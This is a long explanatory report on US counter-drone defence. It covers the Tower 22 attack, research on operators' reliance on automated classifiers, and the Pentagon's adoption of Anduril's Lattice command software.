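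A commander is responsible for weighing the danger from a missile exploding near the base against the danger from the drone, but for those months engineers had in effect made that decision in advance through the settings. An inquiry that looked only at the operations centre could have blamed an operator for a miss that the settings caused. A classifier's threshold can create the same problem if nobody explains it to the people who depend on it.

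Tests also misled the brigade, because it tried prototype weapons on model drones made of different materials, which were easier to shoot down than the real ones. A classifier trained on recordings of stand-in drones could likewise look better than it is. The Army has archived the radar and missile data from all the brigade's drone engagements on a classified network, which could provide more realistic examples. These examples will go out of date, because the militias changed their routes and made their drones' navigation harder to jam during the deployment. The brigade's crews shared new solutions in weekly video meetings, which probably let them adapt faster than collecting new recordings and retraining a model would.

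### The attack on Tower 22

Tower 22 housed about 350 troops near Jordan's borders with Syria and Iraq. The brigade also did security work in Jordan, according to the U.S. Army's *Media Advisory*, but published accounts don't identify the unit that led the outpost's night watch. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation, but the Army withheld over half of its more than 4,500 pages.

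Just after 4 a.m. on 28 January 2024, the night crew received a report that militias on social media were discussing a drone attack. The outpost's second-in-command told the crew to stay vigilant. At 5:30 the crew was watching a US drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the US drone, and a surveillance camera stayed on it. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered people to take cover. At 5:35, before the alarm sounded, a drone hit the living quarters, killing Staff Sergeant William Rivers and Sergeants Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett and wounding more than 70 others.

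The day after the attack, two officials said that defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for the returning one and had not engaged it immediately, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. About a week later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported a different initial assessment by the military, which found that the drone had probably flown too low for the defenders to detect and that the outpost had no air-defence system able to shoot it down.

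The full investigation found that the radar had detected an unknown object and that the crew had failed to examine it. By its account, the friendly drone was a distraction, and the attackers may have timed the strike for its landing. Crew members told investigators that they never saw the attacking drone on their screens. They described two other objects, which they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. Because the Army redacted so much of the report, outsiders can't check whether either object was the attacking drone.

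The crew's most useful option was probably to warn the base. The investigation lists only electronic defences at the outpost, and The Intercept (2024) noted that the Army had not confirmed early press reports of Coyote interceptors there. Jamming might have failed against a drone following a stored route, but four minutes would have given many people time to reach shelter. Ferguson and Lemler write that their brigade's bunkers saved everyone inside them, even when drones hit them directly.

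A soldier told The Intercept that people at small outposts in the region sometimes passed on warnings by knocking on doors. Tower 22 had a loudspeaker, which staff used after the strike to call for blood donors.

A false warning also does less harm than a mistaken shot. It wakes 350 people, whereas a mistaken missile may destroy a friendly aircraft. A crew can therefore reasonably sound the alarm on weaker evidence than it needs to fire, and a system with a classifier could use a separate threshold for each action. The warning threshold still can't be too low, because twenty false alarms a day, as in the earlier worked example, would exhaust people on the base and lead them to ignore the alarms.

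### Who answered for the missed drone

Investigators concluded that the attack was probably preventable. They blamed the operations centre's leaders and crews for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", even though nobody seems to have decided to let the drone through. A 2026 US order to record delay as a "risk of inaction" reflects similar reasoning.

The crew had less authority than its task required. An enlisted leader, not an officer, ran the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Its members were confused about their roles, and their battle drills were inadequate. They were also fatigued from 12-hour shifts, which the Army later cut to eight hours.

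Four months before the attack, Army Central, the regional headquarters, refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The outpost also did not get a radar better suited to detecting drones. Investigators faulted Tower 22's leaders for underestimating the risk, although commanders above them had underestimated it too.

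The Army told Sanders's family that four officers faced disciplinary action. The investigation does not identify them or describe their punishments, and Army Central did not tell The Washington Post who had refused the air-defence system. The public therefore can't tell whether the four included anyone who had decided what equipment the outpost would get.

By contrast, the Army's inquiry into the undetected drone that hit Port Shuaiba in March 2026 assigned no blame. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports that survivors' accounts often conflict sharply with the inquiry's finding that the Army made every effort to protect them. Two inquiries are too few to establish a pattern, but radar records may partly explain the difference. A radar record shows investigators when a crew should have acted. Without one, they have to ask who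 chose and placed the sensors, and those decisions are harder to trace to one person.

### What better classification could have changed

The radars at Tower 22 didn't classify objects as drones, and investigators listed this among the contributing factors. A classifier that labelled the unknown object a drone might have drawn the crew's attention away from the landing of a returning US drone. The label would not have shown whose drone the object was, but the crew already had the US drone on camera, so a second one should have worried them.

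A classifier would have helped only if the radar had a usable track. If the initial assessment was right and the drone flew too low for the radar, there was no track to classify. A classifier can also make a miss harder to catch. If it labels a drone as a bird and the software hides birds to reduce clutter, the operator never sees the track and cannot question the label. Much of the responsibility would then move from the operator to whoever chose the classification threshold and decided to hide those tracks.

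Other failures had little to do with classification. The night crew had no missile and no clear authority to sound the alarm, and a correct label would not have changed either. The brigade's missiles destroyed themselves after crews had identified the drones and fired.

More sensors could help find low-flying drones, but they would also give crews more to watch. In 2026 Jeff Pickler, who commands the Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, said that there are too few people to interpret all the battlefield data now available: "They will never be able to fully process all of that." He was speaking about battlefield data in general, not only drone defence. Business Insider's *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* reports that troops at Dynamic Front, a US Army and NATO exercise in Europe, used the Army's own AI software, which was still in beta testing, to sort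 incoming data and find connections people might miss.

Combining more data may not reduce the load on the people who receive it. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* argues that the Army's new command system, NGC2, could overwhelm company commanders. NGC2's designers recognise the mental burden but assume that units will have enough staff to handle the data. Ferguson and Lemler attribute much of their brigade's success to having nine or more people together in an operations centre, and they doubt that a unit on the move in a larger war could spare that many people.

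## Studies of operators working with automated advice

Automated advice gives operators fewer objects to examine but adds the work of checking the software. Researchers have studied this trade-off in simulators, field exercises and surveys, mostly with students or members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their participants were cadets rather than serving crews.

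### From searching to checking

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a drone-defence simulator in which participants either controlled the defending drones themselves or corrected an AI that was controlling them. Correcting the AI produced better results, and participants found it less mentally demanding, less hurried and less frustrating. Only 11 people completed the comparison, and most participants had no experience of drone control. The questionnaire measured how demanding the work felt, so a low score could mean that the AI helped or that the person had stopped checking it closely.

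In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) of Belgium's Royal Military Academy list six tasks for counter-drone operators: watching the combined display for alerts and unusual tracks, confirming detections, maintaining a track as it passes between sensors, starting identification, alerting other authorities, and logging events. Software can do much of the watching and tracking. To confirm a detection, the operator then has to judge the software's answer, which the researchers warn can take longer if the classifier's reasoning is opaque.

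Doroftei and colleagues drew design principles from simulations, working systems and the trials of COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project on testing counter-drone equipment. They did not run a controlled experiment, kept the systems anonymous, and published no operator numbers or timings. They write that one-click camera control and a single panel of evidence had "clear, measurable impact", but they don't give the measurements. Their recommendations are therefore informed expert judgement, and the paper doesn't show how much each one helps.

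They also propose measures for comparing interfaces:

- the time an operator takes to acknowledge an alert
- the time from selecting a track to having a camera on it
- the time from the first alert to a verified decision that the object is harmless or a threat
- the false-alarm rate
- the number of tracks the interface can handle before it becomes slow

Three of these measure speed. An operator who immediately accepted every recommendation would score very well on them, so a buyer would also need to know how many wrong recommendations operators catch. The false-alarm rate depends on the sensors and the threshold as well as the interface.

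The paper's abstract names one more measure, the completeness of the "evidence bundle", but the paper doesn't define how to score it. The bundle collects the latest camera image, the track's recent history and any radio identification. An inquiry could use it to establish what the operator was able to see. Doroftei and colleagues also propose that the software record why an operator dismissed an alert, a record that would have been useful after the attack on Tower 22.

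### Five seconds to review, four to choose

In *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS* (2024), Zhao, Liu and colleagues report tests of a Chinese system in which one machine-learning model recognises drones in images, another predicts their behaviour, and others propose and compare responses. The commander reviews the identification and picks a response. In three field exercises, the system stopped all 17 drones.

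The timeline of the third exercise shows that the commander spent nine of the first 89 seconds judging the system's output and the other 80 monitoring it. The commander monitored the system for 22 seconds while it searched for the first target, then had five seconds to review the identification and four seconds to select a plan, followed by 58 more seconds of monitoring. Later, the commander stepped in for eight seconds to change a decision.

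Every aircraft in the exercises was a target, so a commander who approved everything would have made no mistakes. The exercises therefore can't show whether five seconds is enough to notice that the system has labelled a friendly drone as hostile. Zhao and colleagues did not measure workload or trust, and they had no comparison group working without the advice. They describe "the system taking over decision-making duties from the users", but also describe the design as "returning decision-making responsibility to humans". An officer could be held accountable for a decision after being involved in it for nine seconds.

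### When a model learns from experts

The system also adjusts its recommendations using operators' feedback and the results of earlier engagements, so it can come to reflect the operators' judgement. Developers can capture human judgement more directly by asking experts to rate how threatening a set of example tracks is, then training a model to reproduce the ratings.

For a model trained on experts' threat ratings, accuracy means agreement with those experts. Wreckage can show whether a classifier was right to call an object a quadcopter, but there is often no such check on a threat rating. A model that matches 95% of the ratings may not be right 95% of the time, because it will repeat any mistake the experts share. If the experts all gave low ratings to unknown objects that appeared while a friendly drone was landing, the model would too. An officer trained by those experts would probably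 see nothing wrong, and the model's agreement would look like a second opinion even though both had learned from the same people.

A model can also help by giving a tired night crew the judgement of rested specialists, and it will rate the same track the same way at 5 a.m. as at noon. Developers could also preserve the experts' disagreements. If half of them rated a track as dangerous and half as harmless, a display that shows this split is more useful than one that shows an average score of "medium".

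Letting the software learn from operators during use is riskier. If a commander accepts a plan within four seconds, the software could count that as approval, though the commander may simply have been rushed. Results can correct some of these errors, but a successful interception doesn't prove that the drone was hostile. An inquiry could trace a rating to people only if the developer had recorded who rated the training examples and what instructions they had.

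### Eight drones and one operator

A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers two kilometres in 50 seconds. If sensing and the effector take 20 of those seconds, 30 remain for decisions. At ten seconds per decision, one operator can decide on three drones, so if eight arrive together, the operator has no time to decide on the other five.

Ten seconds is a plausible time for one decision. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), members of the public classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. They clicked on each object to see details such as its speed, altitude and origin, then followed a decision tree. Each decision took 9 to 15 seconds. At 15 seconds, the operator in the example would have time for only two drones.

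If eight drones approach the base and the operator has time to check only three, what happens to the other five depends on the engagement limits. With a human in the loop, the system does not engage those five, and they reach the base. With a human on the loop, the system may engage all eight. In both cases, the software that ranks the threats has a large influence because it determines which drones the operator looks at first.

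With some remedies, an operator still checks each drone separately. Three operators could make nine decisions in 30 seconds, enough for all eight drones, if they divided the tracks clearly. Detecting the drones at four kilometres would give one operator 80 seconds, which is also enough. Both remedies require money and people, and a drone flying low behind a hill may not be visible at four kilometres. One operator could also check all eight in 30 seconds by spending 3.75 seconds on each, but Zhao and colleagues' commander took slightly longer than that just to choose a plan.

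Approving drones in groups is faster than approving them one at a time. In Zhao and colleagues' swarm exercise, which took 131 seconds, 12 drones came from three directions, and the decisions treated the drones from each direction as a group. An operator who approves a group is mainly judging whether its members belong together. If each of eight drones had a 95% chance of being hostile, and the errors were independent, the chance that all eight were hostile would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so in roughly one group in three the operator would approve an attack on at least one drone that wasn't hostile. Errors within a real swarm are probably not independent, since its members look and fly alike. The greater danger may be that a friendly drone crosses the swarm's path and the software adds it to the group.

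Delegation means letting the software decide on some tracks and refer the rest to a person. Kaza and colleagues tested how to make that choice. They first measured how people's accuracy changed when they had two minutes to classify between 6 and 15 objects. When followed correctly, the decision tree for classifying objects caught 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. The results fitted fairly well with a simple model in which people classify one object every 12 seconds and the computer labels the rest as hostile or not at random, with equal odds. With 15 objects, the model predicts that about 75% of hostile objects are caught and 20% of the others are wrongly flagged. The researchers discarded the results of 10 of the 28 participants, who had completed less than 55% of the tasks, so the experiment may understate the effect of overload.

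In the second experiment the automation used a simpler decision tree, not machine learning, and it was less accurate than the person's. A missed hostile object cost 12 points and a false flag cost 8. If *p* is the chance that an object is hostile, judging from the automation's data, the expected costs are

cost if the automation decides = the smaller of 8(1 − *p*) and 12*p*

cost if the person decides = 8(1 − *p*)*f* + 12*p*(1 − *d*)

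Here *d* is the share of hostile objects the person catches at that workload, and *f* is the share of other objects the person wrongly flags. The automation refers the objects for which the person's decision would reduce the expected loss most. With *d* at 87% and *f* at 4.6%, the expected loss for an object with *p* = 0.4 is 4.8 points if the automation decides and about 0.8 if the person does. At *p* = 0.02, it is 0.24 if the automation decides and about 0.39 if the person does, so a human check would make the expected result slightly worse.

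The method clearly outperformed a policy that referred seven objects per round regardless of what the automation had observed. Only 14 people produced valid results, but the difference was much too consistent to be due to chance.

The method works only if *p* is about right. A classifier that was not trained on a certain type of drone may give it a *p* of 0.02, and nobody will review it. The operator reviews only the tracks that the classifier scores as uncertain, and so misses its confident errors. Control over the delegated tracks passes to whoever set the costs and tested the classifier.

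### Do people follow wrong advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on this question, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries and used military aircraft rather than drones. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

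Participants switched their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. People who got every practice question wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

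These differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment shows who is more willing to take AI advice, but those percentages don't measure how often people gave up a correct answer.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their mistakes with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, these rates were about 8% for cadets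 and 18% for the survey group.

West Point's training may explain the gap, but the study can't separate it from other causes. The cadets volunteered, all attended an American academy, and did the task three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They also scored higher in practice, with 77% correct against the public's 52%. A difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, although the cadets' figure rests on only 20 mistakes.

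The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that rejecting good advice is the more common error. That figure is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say it covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people did five easy trials each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, which gives about 1,580 trials with AI advice. The published table has 1,592, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

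Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew overruled it.

Neither experiment tested what people do when the software gives no warning, a gap that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Explanations, confidence displays and enforced checks

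An explanation could help an operator recognise bad advice. Doroftei and colleagues report that operators were better at judging the software's reliability when it gave a short reason for changing a classification, such as which sensor had caused the change. They base this on observations from trials rather than on published data.

Explanations can overwhelm people who are supervising several drones. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of search missions in which several drones explained their actions on screen. When events happened simultaneously, 83% of the students could not understand or validate them all. The researchers then changed the display to give a full explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This reduces reading, but operators don't get the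 full explanation when a drone is confident and wrong. One of the recordings showed a drone following a ball it had mistaken for a person.

Explanations also take time to read. If each one adds three seconds to a decision, the operator facing eight drones can decide on only two. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. It found more support for designs that make people verify the answer independently.

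A confidence display is quicker to read, but it helps only if the number is accurate for the drone and conditions. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of the advice from "extensively tested" advisers and 4.6% of the advice from those still in testing. The researchers chose correct and incorrect advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the labels were unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of well-judged trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told, but a misleading label in the field would influence them in the same way.

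*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. Before a public event, a security officer trusts a radar system because it has performed well against fixed-wing drones, and assumes that the threat at the event will also be fixed-wing. However, the developer trained the system on too little data from rotary-wing drones, such as quadcopters. A display listing the types of drone used in testing would show the officer this gap, whereas a single confidence score might not.

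Greater accuracy can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software may still be worth having. Suppose one classifier is wrong in 5% of cases and its operators catch half of the errors, while another is wrong in 1% and its operators catch none. The second leaves fewer errors uncaught, 1% of cases against 2.5%, but its operators' approval adds almost nothing to safety.

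Enforced checks address this more directly. An operator could be required to look at the camera image and record an identification before seeing the software's label. Such a check must use evidence that the software hasn't already counted. In the Tornado case, the software had already counted the missing friend-or-foe reply, so it couldn't serve as a check. Checks also take time, which is shortest during a swarm attack. One-click camera control, which Doroftei and colleagues recommend, would make them faster. A commander could also require a check before a missile launch but not before a warning or a brief burst of jamming.

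Training can also include checks on operators. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI system's output to see whether people catch them by checking the output against other data. In its hypothetical military example, command post leaders might introduce a checklist if many operators missed the same errors. The idea needs testing, and exercises would be a safer place to start than live operations, where some crews expecting planted errors might dismiss a real alarm as a drill.

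### From students to trained crews

Trained crews may do better than students and the public because they know the equipment and the local airspace, but experience doesn't prevent every kind of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes evidence that inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. It also describes a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, which means failing to act because the automation gave no alert. An experienced drone-defence crew could therefore be good at rejecting a wrong label and still fail to notice a drone that the software had missed.

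The aircraft experiments also differ from drone defence in ways that could affect the results. Participants did ten short trials, too few to develop the trust that comes from months of using a system that is usually right. They also had to commit to an answer before receiving advice. If a console displays the software's label from the start, its operators may find it harder to form an independent view. Participants were not tired, had no colleagues to consult and did not risk killing anyone.

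The basic limits on time and attention probably apply to everyone, although practice should shorten each decision. The error rates are much less transferable, so a figure such as the cadets' 3.9% can't predict how often a crew will accept a wrong label. To find out, researchers would need to observe serving operators over full shifts with mostly harmless tracks and a few planted errors, including drones that the software fails to report. They could then measure workload and trust alongside the share of errors the crew caught. Armies that already run counter-drone exercises could collect these data without building a separate laboratory.

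## Lattice, the shared US counter-drone command software

In March 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, chose Lattice as the common command software for US drone defences. The program, made by the defence technology company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into one picture of the air and connects it to jammers, guns and interceptors. Common software makes it easier to add equipment, move it between bases and share tracks. It also makes many bases dependent on one company and vulnerable to the same mistakes.

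### Why the task force wanted common software

The Pentagon set up JIATF 401 in August 2025 to coordinate drone defence across the armed services and with civilian agencies such as the FBI. Its director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that he reports directly to the deputy secretary. The task force tests and buys equipment, oversees the joint counter-drone school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and has clarified what base commanders may do about drones. It is temporary, and Ross expects to return its functions to the services and major commands.

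The services used different command programs, so engineers had to connect each new radar or jammer to each program separately. For example, five programs and 20 devices could require 100 connections, while a single common program would need only 20. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* (2025), Ross compared the aim to home Wi-Fi, where a new device works because its maker followed an existing standard.

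The mismatch also burdened operators. *Warrior Partners with SAE Media's C-UAS Hub* (Osborn, 2025) quotes Colonel John Peterson, director of the Fort Sill school, on "swivel chair operations", in which operators work between several systems.

In autumn 2025 the task force tested the services' equipment in an exercise called Operation Clear Horizon. Special forces soldiers who had recently been in Ukraine flew drones of several sizes against it, controlling them by radio, mobile-phone network, GPS or fibre-optic cable. The task force measured how each service's command software performed and how its workflow affected the results. It concluded that the whole department needed one command system, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations* (2025). The Army's accounts don't include the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the services' software differed.

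The Wi-Fi comparison only partly fits the task force's eventual choice. No single router maker controls the Wi-Fi standard, so a household can replace its router and keep its other devices. The task force did work on data standards, but it also chose one company's product, which may be much harder to replace.

### The contracts

Anduril had already won an Army competition for counter-drone fire-control software in October 2025. Its software was to replace FAAD C2, the Northrop Grumman software that the brigade in Iraq and Syria had used, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril for counter-drone fire control system* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* reports that the Army described the trials as realistic and focused on how easily soldiers could use the software.

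On 13 March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) announced a broader agreement with Anduril, with a ceiling of $20 billion over up to ten years and no commitment to spend that amount. The agreement replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements and covers Anduril's hardware and data services as well as Lattice. The first order, which Fortune (2026) also reports, was for $87 million and bought Lattice as the counter-drone command software. That is less than 0.5% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what the Pentagon will spend on drone defence.

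At a press briefing shortly before the award, Colonel Tony Lindh, the task force's deputy director for acquisitions, called the lack of common command software the "biggest gap" in counter-drone operations (transcribed in Wright, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force*). Ross acknowledged at the same briefing that some people in the services and partner agencies had concerns about a single licence, but did not say what those concerns were.

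The official case for common software is stronger than the published case for choosing Lattice. *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026) quotes Ross saying that testing had shown "a common command and control system is needed", and Lindh calling Lattice "proven". Neither compares Lattice with a rival.

### From a sensor reading to an order

Anduril's public documentation explains how Lattice handles a track. It covers the general product, and the task force's version may have different settings.

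When a radar and a camera both detect a quadcopter and send their tracks to Lattice, the software's fusion engine matches the tracks so that the operator sees one drone instead of two. Lattice keeps classification separate from identification. Anduril's *Entities overview* explains that each object's record has one field for its type, such as "bird" or "UAV", and another for its disposition, such as friendly or neutral.

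A connected sensor can supply the object's type, so a label on the screen may come from another company's classifier. Lattice displays a specific icon only if the type exactly matches an entry on Anduril's list, so small differences in wording between products can lose information. For example, the list includes "UAS rotary wing" but not "quadcopter", so if a sensor sent "quadcopter", Lattice would show only the generic icon for an object in the air.

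Another field can mark the object as a threat or a high-value target, according to Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, the reference for a library for connecting software to Lattice. An operator can override an object's disposition or priority. According to Anduril's documentation, Lattice records who created each order it passes on, who last changed it and on whose behalf. These fields can also name a software service, so the record could help an inquiry establish whether a person or a program started an engagement.

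It is unclear how much of this involves machine learning. Anduril writes in *Principles* that its first surveillance towers used computer vision to sort suspected threats without a human operator. Public accounts of the task force's version don't show which steps use learned models and which follow fixed rules, whether the operator sees a confidence score, or whether a person must approve each engagement.

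Six months before the task force chose Lattice, Peterson described AI in general as a "decision aid" that should identify threats quickly, work out how to engage them and pair "the best sensor to the best shooter". In this description, the commander or operator still decides, and has more time to do so. Anduril puts more emphasis on speed. It promises detection, tracking, classification and engagement "in seconds" in its announcement, reprinted in COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*.

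The two aims can conflict. If software prepares an engagement 20 seconds faster, the commander can let the operator spend those 20 seconds checking it, or fire sooner. Only the first option gives the operator more control.

### Who sets the values behind a ranking?

Public accounts don't explain how Lattice ranks threats, so the following example of how a ranking can carry mission intent is invented.

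A base has one interceptor left, and two drones are approaching. Drone A has a 0.8 chance of hitting a fuel depot, and drone B has a 0.5 chance of hitting a barracks. Someone has given each building a value in advance, and the software calculates

score = chance of a hit × value of the building

The depot has a value of 5, so drone A scores 4.0. The recommendation then depends on the value of the barracks.

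| Value of barracks | Score of drone A | Score of drone B | Recommended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 | B |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| 7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | A |

The sensor data are the same in every row. Whoever entered 7 instead of 10 decided that the interceptor would protect the fuel and leave the barracks exposed. The commander should make that choice, but a staff officer might enter the numbers from the base's protection list, or an engineer might leave a default value in place.

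It also matters when that person chose the values. The right value for the barracks might be 10 at night, when 200 soldiers are asleep inside, and 7 at noon, when it is almost empty. If nobody changes the daytime setting, the software will recommend the wrong target at night even though every sensor is working.

An operator could catch this error only if the screen showed the values. "Intercept A" alone gives an operator no reason to object, but if the screen also shows "barracks: 7, daytime setting", someone who knows that the barracks is full can spot the problem in a second or two. The 0.5 chance of a hit matters just as much but is much harder to check in the time available. Even with the barracks valued at 10, drone A would be the better target if drone B's true chance of a hit were below 0.4.

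The formula also leaves out the interceptor's chance of stopping each drone. If that chance is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, firing at A prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6, and firing at B prevents 0.6 × 5.0 = 3.0. A is then the better target even with the barracks valued at 10. A commander who approves the values would need to know what the formula leaves out.

If drone B hit the barracks, investigators would need to know which values were in use, who had entered them and whether the operator could see them.

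### Gains in flexibility

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the Army can't wait a year to connect a new sensor or effector, according to Soldier Systems Daily. Anduril claims that Lattice can do it in hours. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) reports the company's account of a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, in which Lattice connected a sensor and an effector that the company had not known about in advance, and then made four kills in four attempts. Four attempts are too few to show much about reliability, since a system that succeeds 70% of the time would get four out of four in about a quarter of such trials.

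A later exercise, Falcon Peak 26.2, provides better evidence that other companies can connect to Lattice. US Northern Command, which defends the United States, held it at Yuma in September 2026. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the test organisation had its own copy of Lattice for the first time and that at least 20 suppliers had to connect to it. The exercise included between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept drones, but the article doesn't report how many attempts succeeded, how long each connection took or how many wrong labels the operators noticed.

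Interchangeable parts would also let commanders fit a system to the site. Ross gave the example of a base that needs to detect drones at 20 kilometres rather than 40. That base could use a cheaper radar, and the savings could pay for systems elsewhere. A commander could also borrow a jammer from a quieter base without waiting for engineers to connect it.

Shared tracks can give defenders more time. If a quadcopter is flying towards a base at 20 metres a second and another site's radar shares its track when it is five kilometres away, the base has 250 seconds to respond, instead of the 100 it gets from its own radar at two kilometres. Ross told CTC Sentinel that patrol leaders on the Mexican border asked for this kind of help, with the operations centre's picture on a mobile device, before they asked for new weapons.

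*One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials hope to build a national drone-surveillance network. But Ross said in August 2026 that the task force still had "a ton of work to do". Ross also wants to filter shared data so that decision-makers don't receive more data than they can use.

Lattice could also make staffing easier. Ross said base commanders worry about receiving a $15 million system that costs $500,000 a year to maintain and needs 20 people to run it every day. Some bases borrow crews from other work, such as ten soldiers from a tank unit for six months, and these soldiers may have less training. A common display would give them less to learn, and soldiers who moved between bases would not have to learn a new one.

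Anduril says the software lets one operator manage several threats at once. It may well reduce the time spent switching screens and searching for tracks, but the operator still needs time to judge each target. At ten seconds per decision, the operator in the earlier example could handle only three of eight drones. If a base cut its crew because the software had merged the screens, it might have too few people during a swarm attack. The crew would also still have other duties, such as warning the base.

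### Dependence on one supplier

The Army's reliance on Lattice now extends beyond drone defence. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead work on the shared data layer of NGC2, its new command network, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the network combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers and uses Lattice as its foundation. A serious fault in Lattice, or a dispute over its price, could therefore affect the Army's wider command network as well as its drone defences.

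Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Awards $20B Anduril to Deploy Lattice AI Open Architecture* describes Lattice as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture". It can be both because Anduril owns the software but other companies can connect their products to it. But this kind of openness makes a radar easier to replace than Lattice itself.

Practitioners have raised this concern. In a discussion transcribed by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), one speaker praised an effort to get about 60 companies to open their software interfaces, but thought it shortsighted to aim at one particular platform. Another participant had seen some of the companies demonstrate their connections to Anduril, but had not checked them all. Aviation Week's *Unlocking the Force*, which discusses military networks more broadly, warns that closed interfaces create dependence on a single vendor and calls for independent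 audits of products described as having an open architecture.

The Army has promised that the $20 billion agreement won't replace competition on future programmes. Colonel Guy Yelverton of its counter-drone office said in 2025 that the Army would hold competitions at least every two years. The task force's advice to industry could weaken that safeguard. Lindh told companies that the fastest way to get equipment to troops was to make it compatible with the common software. If suppliers build for Lattice first and crews train on it, a rival would have to be much better to justify switching.

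Evidence about Lattice's reliability is limited and comes mostly from other uses. In September 2025, an internal Army memo described an early NGC2 prototype by Anduril, Palantir and others as a "very high risk" because of security flaws (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army later said it had dealt with several of the risks. The official who signed the memo, Gabriele Chiulli, endorsed enterprise contracts in the Army's March 2026 announcement of the Anduril agreement. The flaws were in an early version of a different system, so they are weak evidence against the counter-drone software.

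In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice failed to follow instructions and automatically went idle. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* recounts this from a Wall Street Journal report and quotes Anduril's response to a series of such stories: "We do fail … a lot." The fault may not have been in Lattice. Even so, while stopping is often the safe response for a boat in a test, a counter-drone system that stops during an attack leaves its base undefended.

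### Updates after crews have trained

Software updates can improve a system that a unit already owns. Ross gave the example of an interceptor drone that would be more capable 12 months after purchase because its owners could load a newer algorithm. Anduril promises continuous improvements to Lattice, based on lessons from its use around the world. Such updates are an advantage against an enemy that changes quickly. Ross said that forces in Ukraine adapt their frequencies and tactics every three to seven days.

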